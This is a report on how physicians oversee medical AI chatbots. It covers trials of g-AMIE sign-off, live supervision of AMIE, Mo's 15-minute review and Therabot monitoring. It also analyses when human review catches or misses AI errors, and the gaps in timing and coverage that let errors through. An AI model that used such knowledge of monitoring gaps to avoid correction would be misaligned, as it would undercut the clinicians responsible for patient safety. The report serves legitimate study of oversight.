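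Physicians who diagnose before seeing the AI's answer probably correct more of its errors but also change more of its correct answers to wrong ones, so whether diagnosing first is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that a physician who sees the AI's answer first corrects 30% of its errors and makes 2% of its correct answers wrong, while one who diagnoses first corrects 50% and makes 8% wrong. With these invented rates, if the AI errs in 40% of cases, 29% of final diagnoses are wrong when the physician sees its answer first and 25% when she diagnoses first. If the AI errs in only 10% of cases, the figures are 9% and 12%. The two orders produce equally many wrong diagnoses when the AI errs in about 23% of cases.

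A hospital can avoid part of this trade-off by requiring a further check when the physician and the chatbot disagree. The physician could order a test that distinguishes between the two diagnoses, or ask a colleague who hasn't seen either. For the man with chest pain, a scan would settle the question. Checking every disagreement takes money and time, so the rule suits dangerous conditions better than minor ones.

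Diagnosing before consulting the AI also eliminates most of the time savings it was meant to provide. The LUMS team found no time savings even when physicians could consult the AI whenever they liked. But a physician's independent judgment can be valuable even when the AI is better on average. In the team's earlier trial, GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than physicians who used it. Yet LUMS reports that physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed.

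### Explanations

An explanation should let a physician see where the AI went wrong. Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without an LLM. The others saw GPT-4's answer by itself, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or with step-by-step reasoning.

The radiologists who saw the reasoning did best. They were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, 7.2 points more often than those who saw only the answer, and 9.7 points more often than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify errors.

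When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses repeated the error in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning repeated it much less often, in about 30% of cases, but no less often than those who saw no real explanation (25% to 31%).

Step-by-step reasoning had an advantage over the answer alone partly because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned that way, getting 80% of cases right compared with 75% when it didn't. In cases where the model was consistently right or consistently wrong across all formats, the reasoning made no significant difference. Those comparisons rest on few cases because the model gave only four to seven wrong answers in each format. GPT-4 alone scored higher than every group of radiologists.

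The poor result for the list is surprising because a differential diagnosis is meant to keep doctors considering alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop looking for others.

Sánchez also cautions that methods for explaining a prediction after the fact only approximate how the model reached it, and that different methods can contradict each other. A persuasive explanation may therefore raise a physician's trust without helping her tell correct predictions from wrong ones. In the dermatology experiment with CORA, physicians similarly tended to abandon correct answers when a citation seemed to support the system's wrong one.

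An explanation is more useful when it points to something the physician can quickly check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. A physician could check a statement that both arms had the same blood pressure against the chart in seconds, but evaluating a page of plausible reasoning about heart attacks takes nearly as long as evaluating the case itself.

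### Loss of skill after routine AI use

All these safeguards rely on a physician who could have made the diagnosis herself. If she uses AI every day, she may get less practice at diagnosing and become a weaker reviewer. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Sánchez's search found only one study that directly measured loss of skill, published by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025.

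The researchers used the records of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared only colonoscopies done without the AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

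The study wasn't randomised, so something other than lost skill may explain the result. If doctors started to use the AI mainly for patients who were likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer of them. The season or the workload may also have changed between the two periods. Three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts, and the study can't show whether doctors had become less skilled or less attentive.

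A patient may well be better off with a doctor who uses the AI, even if the doctor's unaided skill has declined. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also reviews, similar software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The decline in skill matters when the software is unavailable or when the doctor has to notice something it missed.

The Polish colonoscopy result is only an analogy for reviewing an LLM's diagnosis, which depends more on reasoning and less on eyesight. But it suggests how review could gradually stop working. The invented reviewer from earlier in this report catches 60% of an AI's errors and spoils 1% of its good outputs. If her catch rate fell by about a fifth, as adenoma detection did, it would be about 47%. With an AI that errs in 2% of cases, her review would lower the error rate to 1.8% before this decline, but raise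 it to just over 2% afterward.

A hospital wouldn't see this in its ordinary records, which show how the physician and the AI perform together. It would have to measure the physician's performance without the AI from time to time. Sánchez proposes that researchers evaluate such audits as a safety indicator. For an endoscopist, the hospital could measure adenoma detection with the software switched off. A physician who reviews LLM diagnoses could work through a few cases each month before the AI's answer becomes available.

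## Google's test of physician sign-off on an AI consultation

The physicians in Pakistan worked from written cases that already contained the facts they needed. In an AI consultation the chatbot also gathers the facts, so a reviewer has to judge its interview as well as its conclusions. Vedadi and colleagues tested this arrangement in July 2025 with g-AMIE, the Google chatbot described in the first section, which interviews patients but leaves all individual advice to a physician. The "g" stands for "guardrailed", and the original AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) had diagnosed and advised actors playing patients in earlier studies.

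### How the consultation works

g-AMIE consists of three programs, which Google calls agents, all running on its Gemini 2.0 Flash model. The first agent talks to the patient by text. It begins with a general history, and once it can list some likely diagnoses, it asks questions meant to tell them apart. At the end it summarises what the patient has said, invites him to correct or add to the summary, and explains that a physician will read the transcript.

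The second agent reads each reply before the patient sees it and looks for individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation specific to that patient, such as a test, a drug or a change of diet. If the agent finds any, it rewrites the reply, with up to three attempts. One actor asked whether her symptoms could mean cancer, and g-AMIE answered that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities and that a doctor would review her case.

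Google tested how well Gemini could recognise advice by having medical students label 100 older AMIE chats, which averaged 13 turns each. The students didn't always agree with each other, but Gemini matched the final labels on about 96% of turns. If its mistakes were spread at random, roughly four in ten chats would still contain a misjudged turn. Many of those turns would be harmless replies that the agent rewrote unnecessarily, but some would be advice that it let through.

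The third agent writes a medical note in the standard SOAP format: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (measurements and test results), Assessment (the likely diagnoses, with reasons) and Plan (tests, treatment, referrals and follow-up). The agent then drafts a message explaining the diagnosis and plan to the patient in plain language.

The physician reviews all this on a screen that Google designed with ten outpatient physicians. The patient's main complaint is at the top, the full transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. She can edit the note and the draft message, but not the transcript, before sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

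If the second agent works, separating the interview from the advice gives a physician the chance to correct a wrong diagnosis before it reaches the patient. Unlike in live monitoring, she also doesn't have to be available during the chat.

The sign-off rule protects patients from bad advice, but it can also delay urgent advice, because Google's definition of advice makes no exception for emergencies. One actor played Amy Zhang, a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain, who mentioned that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which can mean bleeding in the stomach. g-AMIE replied that it could be a sign of something significant, and later told her to expect instructions by email. If that email took a day to arrive, a real patient would wait that long to be told to go to hospital. A clinic using such a system would need it to alert someone at once in an emergency.

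### Sixty simulated patients

A laboratory that runs clinical exams with actors wrote 60 scenarios for the study. Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat patients, often under a physician's supervision. The 20 early-career physicians, 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants worked under the same ban on advice as g-AMIE and wrote their own notes and draft messages.

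Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed the notes and messages. They didn't know who had conducted the interview, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for what happened to the patient. Finally, 19 independent physicians rated the results using an answer key for each scenario.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
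|---|---|---|---|
| Chats without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Red-flag symptoms covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Messages the overseeing physician accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The raters found that the physicians had definitely given advice in 15% of scenarios and that g-AMIE had never definitely done so. Some of g-AMIE's replies were borderline. It told one patient that a more detailed log of his blood pressure would be helpful "but for now, that's fine", which he could easily have taken as reassurance.

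Red-flag symptoms may point to a serious condition, and each scenario had a checklist of ten. Google had Gemini 2.0 Flash check the top diagnosis in each note against the known answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash isn't an ideal judge because g-AMIE runs on the same model, but the human raters also thought g-AMIE's diagnoses were better.

Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, warn that the workflow suited the AI and probably made the clinicians look much worse than they are. Physicians learn to connect their questions to a diagnosis and discuss it with the patient, and the physicians in this test had no training in withholding it. The table therefore doesn't show that g-AMIE is a better clinician than the people it was compared with.

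The 40% saving in physician time mentioned in the first section doesn't include time spent on follow-up. The physicians declined to send g-AMIE's message in four of the 60 scenarios. If each of those four patients then had a full text consultation, the average physician time would rise from 60% to about 67% of a full consultation, reducing the saving to about 33%.

The reviewers also took slightly longer over g-AMIE's notes than over the human-written ones, probably because g-AMIE wrote more. Seven of them gave interviews afterwards and described the editing as mentally demanding. They were trying to write for the patient, for other clinicians and for billing at the same time.

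The raters approved of the physician's final decision about g-AMIE's message in 50.0% of scenarios, and in another 43.3% they thought she hadn't edited the message appropriately. Approval was lower for the two human groups, at 40.0% and 28.3%. So although physicians sent 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages, their approval didn't reliably predict whether other physicians would consider a message ready to send.

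### What the edits changed

The overseeing physicians thought their edits mattered. Across the three groups, they saw a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections they reviewed. But when the raters compared the diagnoses in g-AMIE's notes before and after editing, they saw no improvement in 93.3% of scenarios and a decline in 21.7%. (The first figure happens to match the share of messages accepted, but the two are unrelated.) Out of 60 scenarios:

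improved = 60 × (1 − 0.933) ≈ 4

worsened = 60 × 0.217 ≈ 13

unchanged = 60 − 4 − 13 = 43

The diagnosis got worse in 13 notes and improved in 4. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time, so chance is a possible but not very likely explanation. Because only 20 physicians did all the reviewing, a few poor editors could also have had a large effect.

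The same reviewers did better with notes written by people. They improved the diagnosis in 12 of the 60 scenarios handled by early-career physicians and in 10 of those handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The reviewers weren't told which notes came from the AI, so prejudice against AI is unlikely to explain the difference, although the length of g-AMIE's notes may have revealed their source.

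A simpler explanation is that the human notes had more mistakes to fix. If a list of diagnoses is already right, editing can't improve it but can make it worse. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest regression towards the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low score to be followed by a more ordinary one. Some of g-AMIE's notes may have scored lower after editing only because their first rating was generous.

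Physicians often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for instance by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis. If they also deleted a less likely diagnosis that was on the answer key, they would have lowered the rating without necessarily harming the patient. Their edits to the plan tended to worsen g-AMIE's choice of tests and improve its follow-up recommendations.

Reviewers were more successful at removing invented facts. Notes sometimes include things the patient never said or misstate what he did say, which researchers call confabulation. The rate was 12.5% for g-AMIE, 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 21% for the early-career physicians, who misremembered things. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so played down an inflamed gallbladder, which typically hurts there. Vedadi and colleagues report that the overseeing physicians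 consistently corrected such mistakes.

A physician can correct a confabulation by comparing the note with the transcript beside it. Improving on the AI's diagnosis is harder, because she is working from the same interview and g-AMIE's top diagnosis was right in about four out of five scenarios. She will often overrule a correct diagnosis unless she has information that the AI lacked.

Physicians also often added escalation, meaning advice to seek more urgent care or a faster investigation. In Amy's case, g-AMIE had recommended an urgent endoscopy, a camera examination of the stomach. The overseeing physician added that she should go straight to hospital if the vomiting returned, especially with blood, severe pain or fever. This edit could save a life, but a rating of diagnostic quality wouldn't reflect it because the diagnosis stayed the same.

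### Symptoms nobody asked about

Amy mentioned the coffee grounds only at the end, when g-AMIE asked whether it had missed anything. "You haven't asked about this," she said, and explained that it worried her. A more reserved patient might have said nothing, and the physician would have read a convincing account of heartburn that left out the coffee grounds.

The nurse practitioner or physician assistant who interviewed the same character asked directly about blood in her vomit or stools. The actor mentioned the coffee grounds and said her stools had sometimes been black and tarry, another sign of bleeding. Black stools don't appear in g-AMIE's summary of its own interview.

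A reviewer can't recover such a symptom from the transcript. If nobody asks about black stools, the transcript of a patient who has them can be identical to that of a patient who doesn't. This limits the share of errors a physician can catch, however carefully she reads. If, for example, a third of a system's harmful errors come from questions it never asked, a physician who corrects all the others will catch only two thirds, unless she notices that a question is missing and contacts the patient.

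To notice a missing question, a reviewing physician has to imagine the interview she would have conducted, which uses some of the time the system was meant to save. The physicians in the study asked for follow-up after only four of g-AMIE's interviews, although it missed an average of between three and four of the ten red-flag symptoms. Missing some is acceptable, because no good clinician would ask about all ten. The raters, who had the answers, thought there was too little information in only 6.7% of g-AMIE's cases.

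Software could help by showing the physician which standard questions the chat left out. Google used a program to check transcripts for red-flag questions, but only to score the study, with checklists written for each known condition. In a clinic, nobody knows the condition in advance, so the checklist would have to cover every serious cause of the patient's complaint.

A physician may miss an omission even when it can be spotted from the transcript. Amy told g-AMIE that she took ibuprofen for headaches. Ibuprofen can cause stomach ulcers, her most likely diagnosis. The message the physician approved advised her to avoid spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol, but didn't mention ibuprofen. The nurse practitioner or physician assistant's plan did advise her to avoid NSAIDs, the group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen.

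### When the AI is better than its reviewer

The worry that physicians might lower the quality of an AI's answers became prominent with *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the trial from the first section in which GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who used it. In late 2023, fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 couldn't have learned the answers in training.

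Physicians with GPT-4 scored two points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial didn't rule out a modest benefit. In a secondary comparison, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but the interval was wide, from 2 to 30 points, because the model had answered each of the six cases only three times.

The trial didn't establish why physicians failed to benefit from such a capable chatbot. One possible reason is that the researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while the physicians used the chatbot as they liked, some for the first time. Sánchez lists other possible reasons, including that physicians may have stuck to their first impression and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but notes that nobody tested these explanations.

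Later trials are more favourable to physicians working with AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes one in which 92 physicians decided how to treat patients in five written cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (95% CI 2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case. Clinicians also did better with a version of GPT customised for collaboration.

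So it is no longer accurate to say that physicians gain nothing from an LLM. But *AI Consilium* points out that physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either of these later trials. The dermatologists who used CORA and the radiologists who used GPT-4 did worse than the AI by itself, though physicians in all these studies did better with the AI than without it.

Newer systems make the problem more pressing. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists who reviewed 302 of those cases. It also reports that a Microsoft system solved difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did in a set of 56, though the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

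Google has since begun a programme called AI co-clinician, in which AI is meant to work with patients under a physician's authority. Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026), in *AI co-clinician*, report that the system made no critical errors, either wrong statements or missing information, in 97 of 98 realistic primary care queries. The 95% Wilson interval for the rate of answers with a critical error is about 0.2% to 5.6%. Google's own test measured how well the system could supply physicians with evidence, not how well it could interview a patient.

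An error rate that low could fall below the threshold described in the first section, below which review does more harm than good. The g-AMIE study suggests that ordinary, experienced physicians can already make the AI's diagnoses worse on balance when they edit them.

### Replies to the argument

All these results come from simulated or written cases, which favour the AI. Goh and colleagues say their trial does not justify using LLMs without physician oversight, because human clinicians had selected and summarised the information beforehand. In the g-AMIE study the AI collected the information itself, but from actors who had a script and could type clearly. The reviewing physicians had no prior knowledge of the patients that they could add. Google Research later tried AMIE with real patients, but a physician watched each chat live, so that trial doesn't show what sign-off would add.

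The physicians were also new to the tool. They had instructions but no practice reviewing AI consultations, and the screen didn't show whether they were working in a clinic or an emergency department. Vedadi and colleagues expect training to improve the results. It may help less than they hope, since the physicians in the LUMS team's first trial had taken a 20-hour course on LLMs and GPT-4o alone still outscored those who used it.

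The raters may have been wrong, too. When one experienced physician considers an edit important and another considers it useless, either could be right. The reviewers and raters may also have had different purposes in mind, such as billing or reassuring the patient. These are good reasons to doubt the ratings of the messages, but weaker reasons to doubt the ratings of the diagnoses, because the raters had an answer key for the diagnoses and the reviewers didn't.

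The best defence of review is that it is mainly meant to stop rare, grave errors, so average quality is the wrong measure of it. Review improved four diagnoses and worsened 13, so its benefits would equal its harms if the average improvement prevented a little over three times as much harm as the average decline caused. That is quite possible, because recognising one heart attack could easily prevent more harm than several notes with less complete lists of diagnoses would cause.

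Sixty scenarios are also too few to show such a benefit. If an AI missed a life-threatening emergency in one consultation out of 200, a study of 60 would have a 74% chance of containing no such case. The reviewers could then only make the results worse, even if they would have caught every emergency the AI missed.

The study doesn't show that the physicians would have caught grave errors. The raters found several cases in which the plan should have escalated the patient's care but didn't. In the experiment with draft messages, only five of 20 physicians flagged the child with ketoacidosis. A hospital that keeps physician review to prevent grave errors should therefore plant some to test whether its physicians catch them.

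It could also stop asking reviewers to improve everything. They could freely correct facts against the transcript and add warnings, since those edits seldom remove a right answer. Before replacing the AI's diagnosis, they would have to speak to the patient or order a test, which might give them information the AI lacked. Google's screen made this difficult because the only alternative to sending the message was a full follow-up consultation. Several physicians said they wanted to be able to call the patient, schedule a test or send an ambulance directly.

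## Physicians watching patient chats as they happen

g-AMIE withheld all individual advice until a physician had signed it off. In a later study in Boston, a version of AMIE told real patients what might be wrong with them while a physician watched. Brodeur and colleagues ran this study from April to November 2025 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, in a primary care practice with about 40,000 patients.

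Each of the 100 patients had booked an urgent visit about a single complaint. Up to five days before the visit, they chatted with AMIE by text on a laptop or desktop computer. AMIE took each patient's history, summarised it and asked the patient to correct any mistakes. It then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician and, if the patient asked, possible next steps.

Seven internal medicine physicians shared the supervision. The physician on duty watched the patient's screen over a video call, with camera and microphone off. That physician could stop the chat for safety reasons or at the patient's request, and went over any errors with the patient afterwards on the same call. A different clinician saw the patient for the visit and was supposed to get the transcript and a summary beforehand.

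### Three remarks and no stops

The supervisors never stopped a chat, but three times one of them addressed the patient, either during the chat or at the end. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected an error about an operation, which AMIE had said was still to come but the patient had already had.

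In the first two cases, AMIE seems to have omitted something or left it unclear. A physician who signs off a chat from its transcript would have to arrange a follow-up to ask about missing symptoms, but the Boston supervisor could ask right away because the patient was already on the line.

The number of stops probably understates how often supervisors saw a problem. Potential clinical harm was a reason to stop a chat, and an emergency that AMIE hadn't ruled out could arguably count. But a supervisor who will speak to the patient in a few minutes has little reason to interrupt. The three remarks are a better guide to how often a physician found something worth fixing. Three in 100 is 3%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 1% to 8.5%.

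Even the remarks include only what supervisors noticed and chose to raise. Physicians who hadn't supervised the chats rated them later and gave AMIE poor marks for how it covered the patient's past illnesses in two chats, family history in four and medicines in one. Nobody planted errors, so the study doesn't show what share of errors the supervisors caught.

### AMIE's diagnoses and plans

Eight weeks after the visits, physicians searched the patients' charts for a final diagnosis. For 88 (90%) of the 98 patients who attended their visit, the final diagnosis was on AMIE's list or very close to something on it. It was among the first three suggestions for 73 patients (75%) and at the top for 55 (56%).

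These figures may overstate AMIE's performance, because many of the clinicians had seen its list. In 52 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and a clinician who had read AMIE's suggestion may have adopted it. AMIE did somewhat better in those cases than in the 46 with a confirming test. That fits this explanation, though conditions that need no test may also be easier to recognise.

Raters compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians' without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. For practicality, 91 of the clinicians' 98 plans got the top mark, compared with 73 of AMIE's. For cost-effectiveness, 86 of the clinicians' plans got it, compared with 66 of AMIE's. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians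 could examine patients and read their medical records.

The raters also gave a poor mark for safety to two of AMIE's plans and none of the clinicians'. AMIE wrote these plans only for the researchers, so the supervisors didn't have to keep them from reaching patients. If a service gave patients full plans, its supervisors might have to intervene more often.

### Who read the transcript

The visit gave clinicians a second chance to correct AMIE, provided they knew what it had said. According to the surveys, clinicians had a chance to read the transcript or summary in 44 of the 98 visits and no chance in 16. The other 38 visits had no survey, so the true share of visits where clinicians had that chance is somewhere between 45% and 84%.

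Part of the problem was that AMIE had no connection to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to email the transcripts. When a resident (a doctor still in training) saw the patient, the transcript went to the resident and not to the senior physician overseeing the visit. The senior physician, whose experience might have helped them spot an error, would have had to hear about one from the resident.

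Clinicians who could read the material called it helpful in 75% of their 44 surveys, and in 57% they said it had definitely or probably changed what they did. An AI that influences the visit this much needs a clinician who questions its suggestions, and the supervisors warned that clinicians might settle on AMIE's diagnoses too early.

### What the supervision prevented

By the rule of three, up to about 3% of such chats could still need a stop. Halfway through, the researchers replaced the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. If the two models differ in safety, each has to be judged on its own 50 or so chats, which can rule out only stop rates above about 6%.

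The physicians were also unlikely to need to stop a chat, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. The study therefore didn't test whether AMIE would send a patient to hospital who needed to go. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, more than half of whom were over 60. They also knew that a physician was watching, which probably discouraged some from challenging AMIE with things they had read online.

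Even this screening missed two of the 114 patients who started a chat. They wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their booking, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, and the researchers excluded both. At that rate, a service with 1,000 chats a day would see about 18 such patients. A physician watching live is well placed to spot them and take over.

Because every patient had a supervisor, the study can't show what the supervision prevented. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, acknowledge that without a controlled comparison, the study supports no quantitative claims about AMIE's benefits. It also supports none about the benefits of supervision. All 100 patients might have been fine without supervision, or the advice on when to seek emergency care might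 later have kept one of them from ignoring a dangerous symptom.

To find out, researchers could randomly assign chats to live supervision or to review soon afterwards, and have independent physicians count the chats that led to harm in each group. If harm follows 1% of chats without live supervision and supervision halves that rate, the trial would need about 4,700 chats in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

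An app can reach that many people more easily than a single clinic can. Tan and colleagues offered their study of visit preparation to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health app, but they compared three chatbots, not different kinds of supervision.

### Mo: a physician reads each reply within 15 minutes

Alan, a French health insurance company, runs a chat service where members can ask a doctor for medical advice. In 2024 it added Mo, a chatbot that answers patients directly, supervised by the service's general practitioners (GPs). A GP must rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes of it appearing. She can stop Mo at any time or hide a message from the patient, in which case she has to take over. At the end she reviews the whole chat and checks in with the patient.

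*Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that Alan ran over three weeks. Mo first excluded 41% of conversations because they concerned insurance or administration or showed signs of mental distress. Alan offered Mo to patients in 474 of the remaining 926 conversations and left the rest to GPs alone. Patients completed 298 chats with Mo.

Mo sent 1,265 messages. The GPs rated 45 of them poor and hid three, or about one in 420. They found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one of the 298 completed chats (95% interval 0.06% to 1.9%) but considered none dangerous overall. Lizée and colleagues say the hidden messages harmed nobody.

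The trial randomised patients to compare their experience, and those offered Mo were slightly more satisfied. The GPs rated safety only in chats with Mo, so the trial can't show whether Mo made more mistakes than they did. Human doctors did make mistakes, as in one chat without Mo where a physician diagnosed a child too quickly and never answered the parent's question. Nobody outside the service checked the GPs' ratings, and most of the researchers were Alan employees with stock options.

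Mo typically replied in 0.2 minutes and patients in 1.1, so an exchange took about 1.3 minutes. Mo sent about four messages per completed chat, which would take five to six minutes at that pace. A GP could therefore meet every fifteen-minute deadline and still not read Mo's first message until the patient had read the last one.

By then the patient could have taken a tablet or decided not to call an ambulance. Hiding a message doesn't make him forget it, and he may no longer be looking at the chat. When Alan offered Mo to patients, 11% didn't respond within 15 minutes, probably because they weren't watching the screen. In urgent cases the GP can contact the patient directly, which corrects a dangerous error better than posting a new message does.

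### Therabot: staff monitor messages from people in treatment

Researchers at Dartmouth College built the chatbot Therabot to treat mental health problems, which the researchers in the Boston study and Alan both tried to keep away from their chatbots. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* summarises a trial with 210 adults who had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some got Therabot for four weeks of treatment and four more of optional use, and the others joined a waiting list.

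Symptoms improved more among people with Therabot. But staff monitored the chatbot for everyone who had it, so the trial, like the one in Boston, can't show what would have happened without the monitoring.

Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a patient expressing suicidal thoughts. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies from Therabot, some of which gave medical advice. Users sent an average of 260 messages each. If half of the 210 participants had Therabot from the start and nearly all of them used it, they sent about 26,000 messages, and staff corrected roughly one reply for every 2,000 messages sent.

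A catch rate does not count the 15 safety interventions, which are also a benefit of monitoring. A patient can be in danger even when the chatbot has answered him well, and someone may then need to contact him. Improving the AI would reduce the number of corrections (13 here) but not necessarily the number of interventions.

How well this protects patients depends on how soon staff read the messages. According to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*, one researcher, Jacobson, personally monitored every message. Nobody can do that around the clock, and Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that use rose at times such as the middle of the night. If a patient writes at 3am and staff read his message at 8am, he has only the chatbot's response for five hours. In that time he could skip his medication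 on bad advice, and a suicidal patient could die.

Software can shorten the wait by alerting staff to worrying messages. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a small study of another chatbot, 8% of participants triggered an automated alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none required contacting the participant. This takes far less work than reading everything, but it relies on the software to recognise danger. ChatGPT Health's crisis message disappeared when a suicidal patient's test results were added, which is a reason not to rely on automated alerts alone.

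### What it would cost to watch 1,000 chats a day

The staffing estimates below are illustrative and use invented times per chat. The estimate for live monitoring is based on a 20-minute chat, plus ten minutes to set up the call and talk to the patient afterwards. For Mo's design, a GP spends half a minute on each of four messages and three minutes on the final review and check-in. Therabot's users averaged about 15 minutes and 11 messages on each day of use, and a staff member might read those messages in three minutes. In the last row, software flags 8% of chats and staff spend five minutes on each.

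| Design | Staff minutes per chat | Staff hours per day | Staff needed, at 7 hours each | When a correction can arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | 30 | 500 | 71 | During the chat or just after it |
| Review within 15 minutes | 5 | 83 | 12 | Often after the chat |
| Staff read every chat later | 3 | 50 | 7 | Possibly the next morning |
| Staff read flagged chats only | 0.4 on average | 7 | 1 | After the alert, or never if there is none |

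Live monitoring costs six times as much as Mo's design because the physician has to wait while the patient types. The Boston supervisors said that older patients often took longer because they typed slowly and had more medicines and illnesses to describe. If the chat took 40 minutes instead of 20, live monitoring would need 119 physicians. The other designs would need few extra staff if the chat took longer only because the patient typed slowly.

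In half an hour, a physician could also have interviewed many of these patients herself. Brodeur and colleagues call their supervision resource intensive but suggest it could serve as a gold standard for safety. This supervision makes sense for a trial of a new system, but a clinic that used it permanently would save little or no physician time.

A clinic could have each physician watch three chats at once. If she still spent ten minutes alone with each patient, the clinic would need about 40 physicians instead of 71. But people are especially likely to miss a computer's errors when they are juggling tasks.

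Boredom could also make supervisors less alert. The seven Boston supervisors watched an average of 14 chats each over the whole study, while a full-time supervisor would watch 14 a day under the assumptions in the table. The Boston study therefore can't show how alert a supervisor would be after a year in which almost nothing went wrong.

The same invented minutes give a rough estimate of staff time per intervention. In Boston, 50 hours of supervision led to three remarks, or about 17 hours each. Alan's GPs would have spent about eight hours for each message they hid. Therabot's staff would have spent about 120 hours on 28 interventions, or just over four hours each.

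These interventions differ too much in importance to compare strictly, but it makes sense that staff stepped in more often for people with mental health problems than for patients already screened for emergencies. A delay would also harm those people most. A service that can afford only a few live supervisors should assign them to its riskiest chats, including those at night, and use slower review for questions where correcting a mistake can wait.

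## AI that checks the clinician in Kenyan primary care

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an AI to check its clinicians. Most are clinical officers, not physicians. They study for three years, complete a supervised internship and then diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no senior colleague to ask.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the case of a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow box on her screen advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says that on any other day she would have sent him home.

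### How AI Consult works

The tool, AI Consult, runs inside Penda's electronic record system. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Penda introduced in January 2025. When the clinician fills in certain fields, such as the notes, diagnosis or medicines, and moves on, the system sends the text, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's instructions include Kenyan treatment guidelines and details of how Penda's clinics work. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

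A green checkmark means the model found no problem. The clinician may open or ignore a yellow bell. A red pop-up signals a possible danger, and she must acknowledge it before continuing. She can then change her decision or keep it. The patient never sees the tool.

In one visit, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole to a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. The clinician then received a red alert that the stool test had found no parasite for the drug to treat. The clinician removed the prescription and kept the rehydration salts.

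### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool at 15 clinics. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. The researchers excluded visits in which clinicians from both groups saw the patient.

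The paper reports 39,849 visits, but its counts for the two groups add up to 39,579. Two digits seem to have been swapped, since the paper's tables list 20,589 visits with the tool and OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) lists 20,859. The error doesn't affect the results.

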